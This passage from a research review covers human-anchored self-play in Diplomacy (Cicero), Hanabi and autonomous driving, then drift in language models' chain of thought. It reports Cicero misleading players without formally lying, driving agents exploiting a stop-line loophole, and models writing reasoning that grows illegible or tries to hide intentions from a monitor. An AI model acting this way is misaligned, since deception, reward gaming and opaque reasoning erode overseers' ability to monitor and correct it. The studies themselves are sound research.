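Strong moves alone could have produced the score, so it does not show how much the conversation helped. A more direct measure is how often per game a player supported another player's move, or had their own move supported by another player, and the two orders matched. The researchers counted this for Cicero's actual orders and for the orders it would have given before any messages in the turn. They also computed what Diplodocus-High, which ignores messages, would have ordered in the same positions.

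| Orders | Matching support moves per game |
|---|---|
| **Diplodocus-High** | 1.6 |
| **Cicero before the turn's messages** | 2.1 |
| **Cicero after the turn's messages** | 2.6 |
| **Human players in the same games** | 3.5 |

Conversation therefore improved Cicero's coordination with people, but people still coordinated better. Cicero considered only how messages would affect orders in the current turn, not how they might build or damage a relationship over several turns.

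### Was Cicero honest and cooperative?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it spoke with. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested its honesty and persuasiveness in 24 new games, each with two to four human players and Cicero in the remaining seats. This time the people knew they were playing with a machine. They marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie.

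Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally skilled.

To assess honesty, Wongkamjan and colleagues looked for broken commitments, in which a player promises a move and then orders a different one. They trained a program to extract promised moves from messages and compared these with the final orders.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Messages the recipient thought were lies |
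|---|---|---|
| **Cicero to a person** | 0.8% | 14.4% |
| **Person to a person** | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| **Person to Cicero** | 1.2% | – |

Cicero broke commitments about half as often as people did, yet players suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. They were poor at spotting lies, and correctly identified only five in the messages between people. They may have suspected Cicero because it made errors and contradicted itself, or because they knew they were playing with a machine. People also lied more to Cicero. They marked about 5% of the messages they sent to it as lies, compared with about 2% of those they sent to each other.

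The low rate of broken commitments fits Cicero's design, since Cicero bases its messages on orders it plans to give. But the measure is weak. Only about half of the messages the program flagged were real broken commitments, and it missed about 29% of all real ones. It also checks only promises about specific moves, so it doesn't count a false promise of alliance.

Cicero can also mislead other players without breaking a promise or lying about its planned moves. It recalculates its plan after every message, so a sincere statement can become false a minute later, and Cicero does not have to tell the other player. The filter that protects its score removes messages that would reveal an attack to the victim. Human players also withhold such messages, and Cicero's model of when and to whom to write learned from them.

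Cicero was clearly worse than people at persuasion. Wongkamjan and colleagues had human players enter their planned orders before each negotiation, and recorded Cicero's plans. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient adopted a suggested move that was not in their original plan. People and Cicero each made such suggestions in about 8% of their messages. People persuaded other people 21.1% of the time, while Cicero persuaded people 10.9% of the time. The program was more reliable here, and 81% of the cases it flagged were correct.

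The researchers also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which only three of the seven could send messages. Depending on the game, the three sent ordinary messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Players sending the best kind of message averaged 0.2 more supply centers than those sending random ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. This suggests that Cicero's wins came mostly from its moves, though copies of Cicero may respond to messages less than people do.

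Players also learned to recognize Cicero. Their F-score, which combines how many of the bots a player finds with how often the player's accusations are right, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. Even first-time opponents reached 0.77. Going unnoticed by people who are not looking for a machine is therefore weak evidence that an agent has kept human conventions.

These results suggest a drawback of the separation. It kept Cicero's language readable and mostly tied to its real plans, but it also meant that Cicero never learned from experience which messages persuade people. Training the language on reward might have taught it that, but might also have taught it to exploit its training partners, as in the simulated games with imitators.

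### Diplomacy agents built on language models

More recent Diplomacy agents start from general language models, which already write fluent English and know something about the game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that lets such models play the full game, including negotiation, without further training. The researchers refined the written description of the position until a 24-billion-parameter model could reliably finish games. Larger models played best, and smaller ones played adequately.

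This takes Cicero's separation further, since game results do not train the agent at all, so its messages cannot drift through self-play. But its moves also have no human anchor. Larger models did better against other models, which does not show that any of them would coordinate well with people. The persuasion case studies in *Democratizing Diplomacy* concern models playing in its own software.

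Fine-tuning language models on Diplomacy has so far focused on moves. *DipLLM* (2025) trained a language model to play no-press Diplomacy, writing a turn's orders as a sequence instead of choosing among complete sets. The training aimed at an equilibrium policy, and the agent outperformed Cicero in no-press play with 1.5% of the data Cicero needed. The comparison came from games among agents, and DORA's record shows that such results may not carry over to games with people. The agent also does not negotiate, so its results don't show whether reward would change a modern language model's messages.

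Other research has begun to separate negotiation from play. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) ran each of its Diplomacy settings twice, with and without a negotiation phase, and had two to five models share the seven countries. When one model controls several countries, there are fewer separate parties to persuade. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) argues that studies of language-model agents have mostly looked at who wins and neglected what the players say. It uses a language model to label the tactics in negotiation messages, compares agents with people, and relates the tactics to success. That comparison is closer to what Cicero's critics wanted to know, although a language-model judge may recognize its own kind of negotiation more readily than a person's.

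## How good the human anchor must be: evidence from Hanabi and driving

Diplodocus and Cicero took their human conventions from networks that imitate people, and those networks make mistakes. Cicero's network treated a thank-you as proof of an agreement, and the simulated players in its tests acted friendlier toward anyone who messaged them often. An agent that trains with such a network, or under a penalty for deviating from it, can inherit its mistakes or learn to exploit them. Hanabi researchers have tried to fix the imitating network, and driving researchers have measured how much human data it needs.

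### Faults of an imitated partner

Hu and colleagues describe the problem in their 2022 paper on Hanabi, which used about 240,000 two-player games from the site BoardGameArena, not filtered by skill. A single network that imitates players of all levels usually plays like an intermediate one and often scores below the average of the people it copies. An agent that trains only with this network never plays with a strong partner.

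Hu and colleagues' own network was an exception to the complaint about low scores. It averaged 19.72 points when playing with a copy of itself, while the recorded games averaged 15.88. They explain that the network always played its most likely move, which removes many of the occasional mistakes that individual players make.

The network is also unreliable outside the records, because it has learned only how people respond to hints that people give. After a hint that no person would give, it still produces some move, and that move may happen to help. Reinforcement learning can find these accidents and build on them. A person who receives such a hint may be confused, or may quit because the partner seems to make no sense.

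Hu and colleagues trained a Hanabi agent for reward alone with the human-imitating network as its fixed partner, as BRBot was trained in Diplomacy. The pair averaged 23.19 points, about 3.5 more than two copies of the network playing together. Part of that gain comes from the agent playing better than the network. But Hu and colleagues consider the score high for such a weak partner and suspect that the agent overfit to the network's quirks.

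Real people also make moves that the agent's practice partner never made. These can lead to positions that the agent's network was not trained on, where its choices can be arbitrarily bad.

### The three steps of piKL3

Hu and colleagues' method, piKL3, uses the KL penalty at three points, each aimed at one of these faults. The first step replaces the single average player with a range of partners:

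1. Train a network to imitate the human games. This is the anchor, and it never changes.
2. Train a second network to guess a player's hidden cards from the course of the game.
3. Generate 250,000 new games in which both players use piKL search. On each turn, the search simulates about 10,000 continuations and weighs their average scores against the anchor.
4. Before each game, draw a separate λ for each player, from ranges centered on 1, 2, 5 and 10.
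5. Train a new network to imitate these games, with the range of λ as an extra input.

The values of λ are large because Hanabi scores run to 25. With λ = 10, piKL cuts the odds of a move that would lose 20 points by a factor of about 7, but cuts the odds of a move that would lose one point by only about a tenth. The resulting player keeps most human habits and avoids the worst blunders. With λ = 1, the odds of the one-point mistake fall by a factor of 2.7. Playing with a copy of itself, the new network averaged 21.81 points at the weakest level and 22.66 at the strongest. Generating the games took 500 GPUs 42 hours.

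The second step trains a best response to this new network, whose skill level changes from game to game. The agent chooses its moves by the rule that Cicero uses for its own orders, adding λ · ln τ(a) to each move's expected score, but with λ at only 0.1. If people make one move 100 times less often than another, the agent will choose the rarer move only if it expects that move to score about half a point more. This rules out odd moves that score slightly better, but not a trick worth several points. The trained agent averaged 23.0 to 23.3 points with its partners, 0.7 to 1.2 more than the partners score with copies of themselves. The smaller gain fits the idea that the agent exploits these partners less, though scores also become harder to raise as they approach 25.

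In the third step, the agent searches during real games, simulating about 5,000 continuations per move. The anchor is now the agent's own trained policy, with λ = 2, so the agent departs from that policy only when the difference in expected score is large. The search is meant to catch disastrous moves in unfamiliar positions, since a few simulated turns often reveal that a move would lose the game.

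### Two experiments with people

Hu and colleagues first recruited 56 testers through game forums, social media and advertisements. Each tester played one game with piKL3, one with the plain best response to the imitating network, and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The order was random and all names were disguised. Both agents waited before some moves to hide that they were machines. A pair that lost all three lives scored 0.

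| Testers, by their own rating | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 56** | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| **2 newcomers** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| **17 beginners** | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| **23 intermediate players** | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| **14 experts** | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

piKL3's 0.45-point lead over the plain best response was not statistically significant. Across all 56 games, piKL3 scored 25 more points, and 20 of them came from games with the two newcomers. With beginners and intermediate players, the plain best response did slightly better.

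Both agents had higher average scores than the human experts. If we treat the scores as independent, piKL3's lead of 2.64 points over the experts is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The experts scored much higher than either agent with expert testers and much lower with beginners. Hu and colleagues note that advanced players mostly play with people they know, and that their community shares a few conventions that beginners have not learned.

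The human records also include few experts, who tend to play on other sites, so the imitating network had few of their games to learn from. This may be why the agents were worse partners for experts than human experts were. Any anchor has this limit, since the people in the records may not be the people the agent will meet.

In the second experiment, experts played up to 20 games each, alternating between the two agents. They knew which agent they were playing with and earned 60 cents per point.

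| | Plain best response | piKL3 | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Games** | 111 | 113 | – |
| **Average score** | 21.21 | 22.23 | 0.097 |
| **Perfect games** | 22.5% | 31.9% | 0.058 |

Neither difference reaches the usual threshold of 0.05. The reported standard errors reproduce these p-values only with a one-sided test, which counts the chance of a lead this large for piKL3 but not for its rival. A two-sided test would give about 0.19 and 0.11. The results therefore favor piKL3, but not conclusively.

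Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to test the three steps separately, so any advantage could come from the better partners, the penalty during training or the search during play. They also did not include an agent that used no human data. They list the need for many human games as the method's main limitation, and in the later challenge with imitated Hanabi partners, a best response built on the small public data set did lose to off-belief learning.

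### Thirty minutes of human driving

The same problem arises in driving, where human data is hard to collect but simulated practice is easy to run. If reward depends only on arriving safely, an agent may learn to drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, plus a penalty for deviating from a policy that imitates human drivers. They called this method human-regularized PPO. Over ten random seeds on 50 traffic scenes, the anchored agents reached their goals 91.1% of the time, compared with 93.6% for ordinary PPO, and collided 5.0% of the time, compared with 3.3%. The simulator ran at 2,000 steps per second, so training on 200 scenes took five days,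 which limited how much they could vary the amount of data.

A much faster simulator made that comparison possible. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call their method spiced self-play. They used a public collection of half a million nine-second traffic scenes that Waymo's cars recorded. For the anchor, they kept only the path of the Waymo car, which an expert human drove. They trained four imitating networks on different amounts of this driving: 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours.

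The self-play agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. It trains with up to 31 copies of itself per scene for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. The KL penalty, KL(anchor ‖ agent), has a λ of 0.075. Putting the anchor first probably suits a small data set, because it lets the agent adopt sensible maneuvers that an anchor trained on little driving data wrongly rules out.

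Cornelisse and colleagues tested one agent at a time in 10,000 new scenes, where the other road users replayed their recorded movements. A collision counted as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front of the agent and the agent was moving toward it. A clean arrival means reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving behind the anchor | Anchor alone: clean arrivals | Agent: clean arrivals | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
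|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| **10 minutes** | 24.2% | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| **30 minutes** | 37.1% | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| **3 hours** | 53.8% | 97.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| **30 hours** | 66.6% | 97.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data helped little. For comparison, SMART, a network that imitates traffic by predicting one short movement after another, had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6% after training on the whole collection, about 52 days of driving.

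The gain was partly offset because every anchored agent left the road more often than the unanchored one. The agent anchored with 30 minutes of data arrived cleanly about as often as the unanchored agent. With only 10 minutes of data, total collisions rose and clean arrivals fell.

The anchors drove badly. The 30-minute anchor arrived cleanly in 37% of scenes, while the agent anchored to it did so in 97%. The agent evidently learned to arrive cleanly from the reward, while the anchor influenced choices the reward left open, such as speed and how much room to leave. Agents without an anchor finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average and often squeezed through narrow gaps, while anchored agents took 6.4 seconds, kept larger distances and yielded at intersections. Anchoring also brought the agents' paths closer to those of the recorded drivers, reducing the average error along the direction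 of travel from 13.3 to 5.6 meters.

Collisions also became milder. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%, and the largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 meters per second. The exact figures need some caution because they are not all consistent. Cornelisse and colleagues also report that 61.6% of the unanchored agent's at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 5 miles per hour. Together with the 23.3%, this implies an average change of at least 2.4 meters per second, but they report an average of 2.1.

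"Thirty minutes" also understates the human contribution, because the agent practiced in up to 50,000 recorded scenes, which supplied the road layouts, starting positions and goals. When Cornelisse and colleagues gave the agent only ten scenes to practice in, its at-fault rate was 14% even with the 30-minute anchor. Such scenes are much easier to collect than demonstrations, but they still come from real traffic.

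### Traffic that cannot react

The road users in the test repeated their recorded movements even if the agent was in the way, so the study did not measure how well people and agents adjust to each other.

This also affects the collision figures. Collisions in which something else hit the agent (all collisions minus at-fault ones) occurred in 0.6% of scenes without an anchor, 2.5% with the 10-minute anchor and 1.3% with the 30-minute one. Anchored agents drive more slowly, and the recorded cars behind them don't react. A fast agent reaches its goal and leaves the scene sooner, so it has less time to be hit. Real drivers would avoid many of these collisions, so the total collision figures may make the anchored agents look worse than they are. The at-fault figures, however, favor slow cars because fault is based on what is in front of the agent.

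Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the agents in the 200 scenes where the Waymo car's path crossed other paths most often. They used both recorded traffic and cars that follow a simple rule for keeping a safe gap, which can react only by changing speed.

| Human driving behind the anchor | At fault, recorded traffic | At fault, rule-following traffic |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| **30 minutes** | 2.6% | 2.8% |
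| **3 hours** | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| **30 hours** | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of up to half a point. The benefit of the anchor shrank when the other cars could react, and nearly disappeared with 3 hours of data. With the smaller anchors, the lead over SMART also disappeared in these scenes, because SMART's at-fault rate with recorded traffic was 2.7%.

Training with recorded traffic would have been a poor substitute for self-play. Agents trained only in recorded traffic had at-fault rates of 0.2% to 0.3% there, but 0.8% to 1.2% among copies of themselves. Like the best response in Hanabi, they had adapted to partners that never adapt to them.

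### An anchor from the wrong city

An anchor may also accurately describe the wrong people. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* tested this by training cars to imitate drivers in one city and then testing them in another. People drive on the left in Singapore and on the right in Boston. In one test scene, cars that had learned from Singapore drivers kept left in Boston and collided head-on.

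The researchers then used the Singapore network as both starting point and anchor for self-play on a map of Boston, with a reward for reaching the goal and penalties for collisions and leaving the road. Failures fell from 63.3% to 13.6%, and the same procedure from Boston to Singapore reduced them from 57.7% to 7.7%. In the example scene, the cars now kept right. The anchoring penalty, at λ = 0.08, was weak enough for the reward to overcome a wrong convention. The cars evidently learned the correct convention from the map, which includes the direction of traffic and determines where they start and where they must go.

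Agents trained by self-play without any human model reached their goals almost every time in the new city, but their movements were less human-like. The anchor from the other city therefore still helped, probably by supplying habits of speed and acceleration that the two cities share. The researchers warn that a map doesn't show local courtesies and other unwritten customs. In the two-convention game, nothing in the reward or the surroundings favors either convention, so a wrong anchor would lead the agent to the wrong one.

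### A large reference model

The anchors in spiced self-play are small networks whose input is limited to what one driver can see. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) instead anchors self-play to a large network that was trained on the full Waymo dataset to imitate human drivers and takes the whole scene as input.

At every step, this reference model assigns probabilities to 200 possible short movements for each car. Training penalizes the KL divergence KL(agent ‖ reference), and can add a reward equal to the log probability that the reference model gives to the chosen movement. The reference model is only needed during training. The finished agent has about 65,000 parameters, a fiftieth of the reference model's 3.2 million, and simulates traffic about ten times as fast.

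Chang and colleagues scored realism with Waymo's public benchmark, which simulates each scene 32 times and checks how well the resulting speeds, distances and road positions cover what the recorded drivers did.

| Training | Realism score | Average distance from the human path, best of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| **PPO, no anchor** | 0.710 | 12.7 m |
| **Human-regularized PPO** | 0.716 | 12.3 m |
| **SPACeR** | 0.741 | 4.1 m |
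| **SMART, imitation only** | 0.720 | 1.8 m |
| **CAT-K, an improved version of SMART** | 0.766 | 1.5 m |

The small anchor barely improved on ordinary PPO, while the large one made a clear difference. Most of the improvement came from the KL penalty. In a separate test of the components, an agent with only the task reward scored 0.70, one with the goal reward and the log-probability reward scored 0.69, and one with the goal reward and the KL penalty scored 0.73. The log-probability reward alone favors always choosing the most common movement. The KL penalty also favors randomness, which hurt in the translation game but helps here because real drivers in the same situation do different things.

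A large model can still give a sensible estimate of what people would do in positions that no recorded driver ever reached. It also extends to pedestrians and cyclists, for whom SPACeR scored 0.729 and human-regularized PPO 0.668. But training is slow: SPACeR took 24 to 48 hours for one billion steps, while spiced self-play gets 20 billion in 15 hours. *TerraZero* (2026), which trains driving agents without demonstrations, counts the separate reference model as a drawback and criticizes human-regularized PPO for tying behavior to what the logs contain.

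Chang and colleagues' own results weaken the case for a large model. When they shrank the reference model to 300,000 parameters, its realism score fell to 0.636, but the agent trained with it still reached 0.732. Cornelisse and colleagues got a similar result with their small anchors. Their realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and did not improve with more, though they suspect a better anchor would raise it further.

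The two studies' realism scores can't be compared directly, since even the unanchored agents scored 0.680 in one and 0.710 in the other. Cornelisse and colleagues add that SPACeR's pedestrians and cyclists replayed human recordings during the main training runs, so some of the human-likeness may come from those recordings rather than the anchor.

The benchmark is a doubtful measure of convention. In one scene, the SPACeR agent received a low score for driving straight on, which was legal, because the recorded driver had turned into a parking lot. The benchmark also rewards agents for leaving the road where sensor noise made a recorded car appear to do so. CAT-K's higher realism did not make it safer. Chang and colleagues report that SPACeR collided and left the road less often than the imitating networks.

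### Written rules and no human data

GIGAFLOW has no human anchor. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained a single network on 1.6 billion kilometers of simulated driving, with up to 150 road users in each simulated world. Training took less than ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors.

Their reward contains much of what other methods take from human data. Agents earn reward for reaching goals, staying near the center of the lane and facing along it, and lose it for collisions, hard acceleration, and running red lights or stop signs. They therefore learn which side to drive on from the lane directions on the map. Each agent has randomly chosen weights on these terms and cannot see the other agents' weights. Some agents are cautious, others often run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic, so no agent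 can rely on meeting only one type of driver.

Without further training, the network beat the best specialized systems on three public benchmarks, which cover cities that drive on the left as well as on the right. In 44,097 scenes from Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged five of these to be avoidable and the network's fault.

The most quoted result, an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents, is weaker evidence about driving with people, because every car in that test was a copy of the same network, set to put safety first. Self-play agents in Hanabi also score about 24 points when they play with copies of themselves. On the benchmarks, the other cars followed simple rules or recorded paths, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues stress that all their work took place in simulation.

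The drawback of written rules is that someone has to write them, and Cornelisse and colleagues count nine reward terms that needed individual tuning. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) show what can happen to conventions that the reward leaves out. They followed GIGAFLOW's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they want to put a car on the road. Their networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and performed far worse on the benchmarks, so their results do not show that GIGAFLOW has the same faults.

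The researchers did not penalize crossing the stop line at a side road, because a driver there only has to yield. They then set up 63 encounters between a car on the main road and one on the side road. No cars collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car with priority gave way to the other. Hiding the stop lines from the agents changed the outcome of only one encounter. The copies had a reliable way of deciding who goes first, but it was unrelated to the rule people use.

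A rule in the reward can also fail. The simulation penalized agents for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the incoming lane. In 16% of the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the agent had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. Another penalty could close this loophole, but they have found no general way to compute whether a car has properly yielded. They suggest adding human data to self-play for such behavior, as Cornelisse and colleagues did.

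*DriveZero* (2026), a report by a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, makes the opposite case, that human recordings hold a system back because they show only one of many possible futures for each scene and rarely show a driver recovering from a mistake. The team trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning from a random start, using human logs only to set up scenes and goals. The policy averaged 93.57 on the nuPlan benchmark and beat a replay of the human drivers on all three sets of test scenes. A camera-only system that learned from this policy scored 95.3 on another benchmark, where the human driver scored 94.8.

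Those scores reward safety, progress and comfort, and a car can score well on all three while behaving in ways that other drivers do not expect. The nuPlan test was unlikely to reveal this, because its traffic follows a simple rule for keeping distance. The Xiaomi team attributes the small benefit it got from self-play in this test to the traffic. It still uses self-play in the version it is preparing for real roads, because real drivers do not respond the way rule-following cars do.

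## How the written reasoning of language models drifts

The reward used to train language models to reason usually leaves out much more than the Tartu team's reward for its cars, which left out the duty to yield. These models write a chain of thought before they answer, and people read it to find mistakes and check for bad intentions, but the reward often depends only on the answer.

### Reward for the answer alone

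The standard method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs problems whose answers a program can check. A typical round has three steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, each with its own reasoning and final answer.
2. A program gives an attempt 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
3. Training raises the probability of attempts that scored above the average for that problem and lowers the probability of the others.

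The third step changes the reasoning along with the answer, because both belong to the attempt. But the score does not depend on how the reasoning reads. Sullivan and Koller write the expected reward for a problem x with correct answer y as

π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

where z is a possible piece of reasoning and the sum runs over all of them. The formula for the referential game had the same structure, so here too a model that gives words private meanings earns the same reward, as long as it also reads them that way.

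Training reinforces reasoning that leads to correct answers. When two wordings work equally well, chance can determine which one becomes more common. If a successful attempt happens to contain an odd phrase, training makes that phrase a little more likely, along with everything else in the attempt.

### The model as its own listener

A reasoning model rereads what it has written each time it adds a word, so it resembles a speaker and a listener that train together and share one network. If the way it writes changes, the way it reads can change to match, and the text doesn't have to remain understandable to anyone else.

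The comparison is imperfect, because the listener in the cartoon game had only the message to identify the target, while a reasoning model also has the question. The network can also do part of the work in internal calculations that it doesn't put into words. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps of leading open models had minimal causal effect on their answers to math questions. If a step has no effect on the answer, there is no pressure for it to keep even a private meaning.

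The speaker in the cartoon game also had the target from the start, whereas a reasoning model writes to find the answer. A line such as "12 + 4 = 16" helps only if the sum is right, and the model can already add in ordinary notation, so a private code for numbers would not help.

The network that writes the reasoning also writes the text that users see, and developers often train that text for clarity and tone. This training can affect the reasoning too. It might keep the reasoning readable, but *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists the shared network among the reasons people fear that reasoning will become harder to monitor.

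### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran an early test of this kind of training on a large model. It trained a base model, which had only learned to predict text, by reinforcement learning without any examples of how to reason. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the reward had two parts. One checked the answer and the other checked that the model had put its reasoning between two tags, and neither depended on the wording.

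The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reasoned well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its text was hard to read and mixed languages. The paper attributes the mixing to a base model trained mostly on English and Chinese. Sullivan and Koller question whether language mixing counts as drift, since bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence.

DeepSeek then built a second model, R1, with countermeasures like those researchers had tried on small agents. It first trained the base model to imitate thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that some of these came from R1-Zero, after filtering and correction by human annotators. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning with an added reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered performance. Later stages returned to imitation and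 then to reinforcement learning, much like supervised self-play. R1's readable reasoning is therefore not evidence that rewarding only answers preserves readability.

### Illegible passages and what they do

R1 still seemed to produce gibberish at times. Jose studied such passages in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). According to Sullivan and Koller's summary, several leading models wrote apparently nonsensical passages within otherwise valid reasoning, and removing the passages considerably harmed performance. They take this as a sign that the text helped the models even though people could not read it.

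Part of this evidence has since weakened. Jose had run R1 through a company that hosts open models. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the researcher nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment with another host. In both versions, R1 answered 100 hard science questions three times each, without seeing the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4o rated its reasoning, giving higher scores to less readable text.

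| | Jose's host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| **Average illegibility** | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| **Rated 7 or higher** | 20.3% | 0% |
| **Correct answers** | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| **Incorrect answers** | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The second host's model was more readable and more accurate, so the first host had probably set the model up badly. On the questions where Jose's copy had averaged 7 or higher, it was wrong 78% of the time, while the second host's copy was wrong 48% of the time. Jose accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated his results, and added that the rater had sometimes marked readable but difficult reasoning as illegible.

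He still finds the removal test interesting because it suggests that models get some use out of text that people cannot read. The test does not show that illegible text works better than readable text would have. In another of Jose's tests, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legibility correlated very little with correctness overall.

### Odd words in OpenAI's models

Some of the strangest published examples come from OpenAI's models. The o3 model wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Sullivan and Koller reprint a passage of GPT-5's reasoning, found by the evaluation group METR, in which "Ear illusions" comes just before a remark about final code steps.

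Researchers and forum users have argued over such cases in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the website LessWrong. One person who studied o3 reports there that its unusual words are very common, and appear more often on science questions than in tests for scheming. The word "overshadow" occurred up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. Another participant quotes figures from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.55% of the reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% in GPT-5. The foreign words often fit the meaning of the English around them, and became more frequent when the reasoning fell into repetitive loops.

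The participants disagree about the cause. One side holds that words will take on new meanings when models are rewarded only for outcomes, unless developers intervene. They consider the readable reasoning of other companies' models weak evidence against this, because outsiders seldom know whether those companies trained the reasoning directly. The other side answers that o3 and its relatives are unusual, and that many companies' models, including some that probably had much more reinforcement learning, write something close to ordinary English. OpenAI's later models might also have inherited o3's habits by training on its reasoning.

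According to the o3 researcher, the endless repetitions seem to have come mostly from safety training applied directly to the reasoning after the main training had ended. Before that stage, the reasoning had no such loops, but some words had already taken on new meanings. The loops are therefore poor evidence about outcome-only reward, and the changed meanings are better.

### A card puzzle in Claude Mythos 5

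Training records can provide better evidence of drift than finished models, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes some. Anthropic's researchers used older Claude models to summarize several hundred thousand transcripts from reinforcement learning and then reviewed the results. In a few training tasks with very long reasoning, Mythos 5 had begun to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis. It usually switched back to a more normal style just before using a tool or replying to a person.

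The most extreme text came from a card puzzle. Near the end of training, most of the model's long attempts began in understandable language and gradually became incomprehensible. One passage reads "9♥-celled-at-t1-dig-⟸-needed-for-5♣", with skull emojis around what seem to be dead ends. Someone who plays solitaire can guess that the nine of hearts goes into a spare cell while the player digs through the first column. Much of the passage looks like compressed notes on the game, but long stretches are unintelligible.

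Here the form of the language drifted, and perhaps its use, starting from readable text as in the cartoon game. The passage was chosen as an extreme example. Anthropic found that the finished model's reasoning was generally dense, telegraphic and full of jargon, and only rarely almost completely illegible. Early users also complained that the model's messages to them were dense, so the change was not confined to text that the reward doesn't apply to. The denser reasoning did not make the model better at concealment either. Mythos 5 generally did worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, in tests where a model tries to hide its intentions from a monitor that reads its reasoning.

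### A measure of drift from human language

These cases show that drift happens, but developers change many things at once, and outsiders cannot tell which of them caused it. Sullivan and Koller instead ask what each kind of training allows in principle. They define a model's language drift as

LD(π) = average over problems x of KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

Here P is the distribution of the reasoning and answers people would write in response to the problem, and π is the model's distribution. Nobody can compute P, but the proofs require only that it exists and stays fixed.

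The human distribution comes first in the divergence, so the measure mostly penalizes a model for dropping things that people write. Suppose people explain a certain sum in one of two ways, equally often. A model that uses the first way 99.99% of the time is perfectly readable, yet its drift is

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9999) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.0001) = 3.9 nats.

Another model writes gibberish half the time and splits the rest equally between the two human explanations, yet its drift is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the model's distribution came first in the KL divergence, as in piKL's penalty, the tidy model would score 0.69 and the gibberish-writing model would score infinity. Sullivan and Koller's measure is therefore a poor guide to legibility.

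### Two theorems about training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the written reasoning and answers in example problems. According to the first theorem, drift has no upper limit when the reward depends only on the outcome, and according to the second, drift under supervised fine-tuning always has an upper limit.

Sullivan and Koller treat a reinforcement learning run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. The first proof builds a bad sequence:

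1. For each problem, find the reasoning that people would be least likely to write.
2. Imagine a model that always writes this reasoning and then gives the correct answer. No model can earn more reward.
3. Mix the starting model with the imagined one, in shares of 1/2 and 1/2, then 1/3 and 2/3, then 1/4 and 3/4, and so on.

The reward never falls, because each mixture gives more weight than the last to the model with the highest reward. But the probability of every human-like piece of reasoning shrinks toward 0, and the drift grows without limit.

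The second proof treats a supervised run as any sequence of models that never gets worse at predicting the training data. It divides the drift into the distance from human language to the data, which training cannot change, and a remainder that depends on how well the model fits the data. Since the fit is never worse than it was at the start, the remainder also has a fixed upper limit. The data need not closely resemble human language, because the limit only has to be finite.

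That limit can be enormous, because it depends on the largest ratio of a text's probability in human language to its probability in the data. If each word of a 100-word passage is twice as likely in human language as in the data, the ratio for the passage is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

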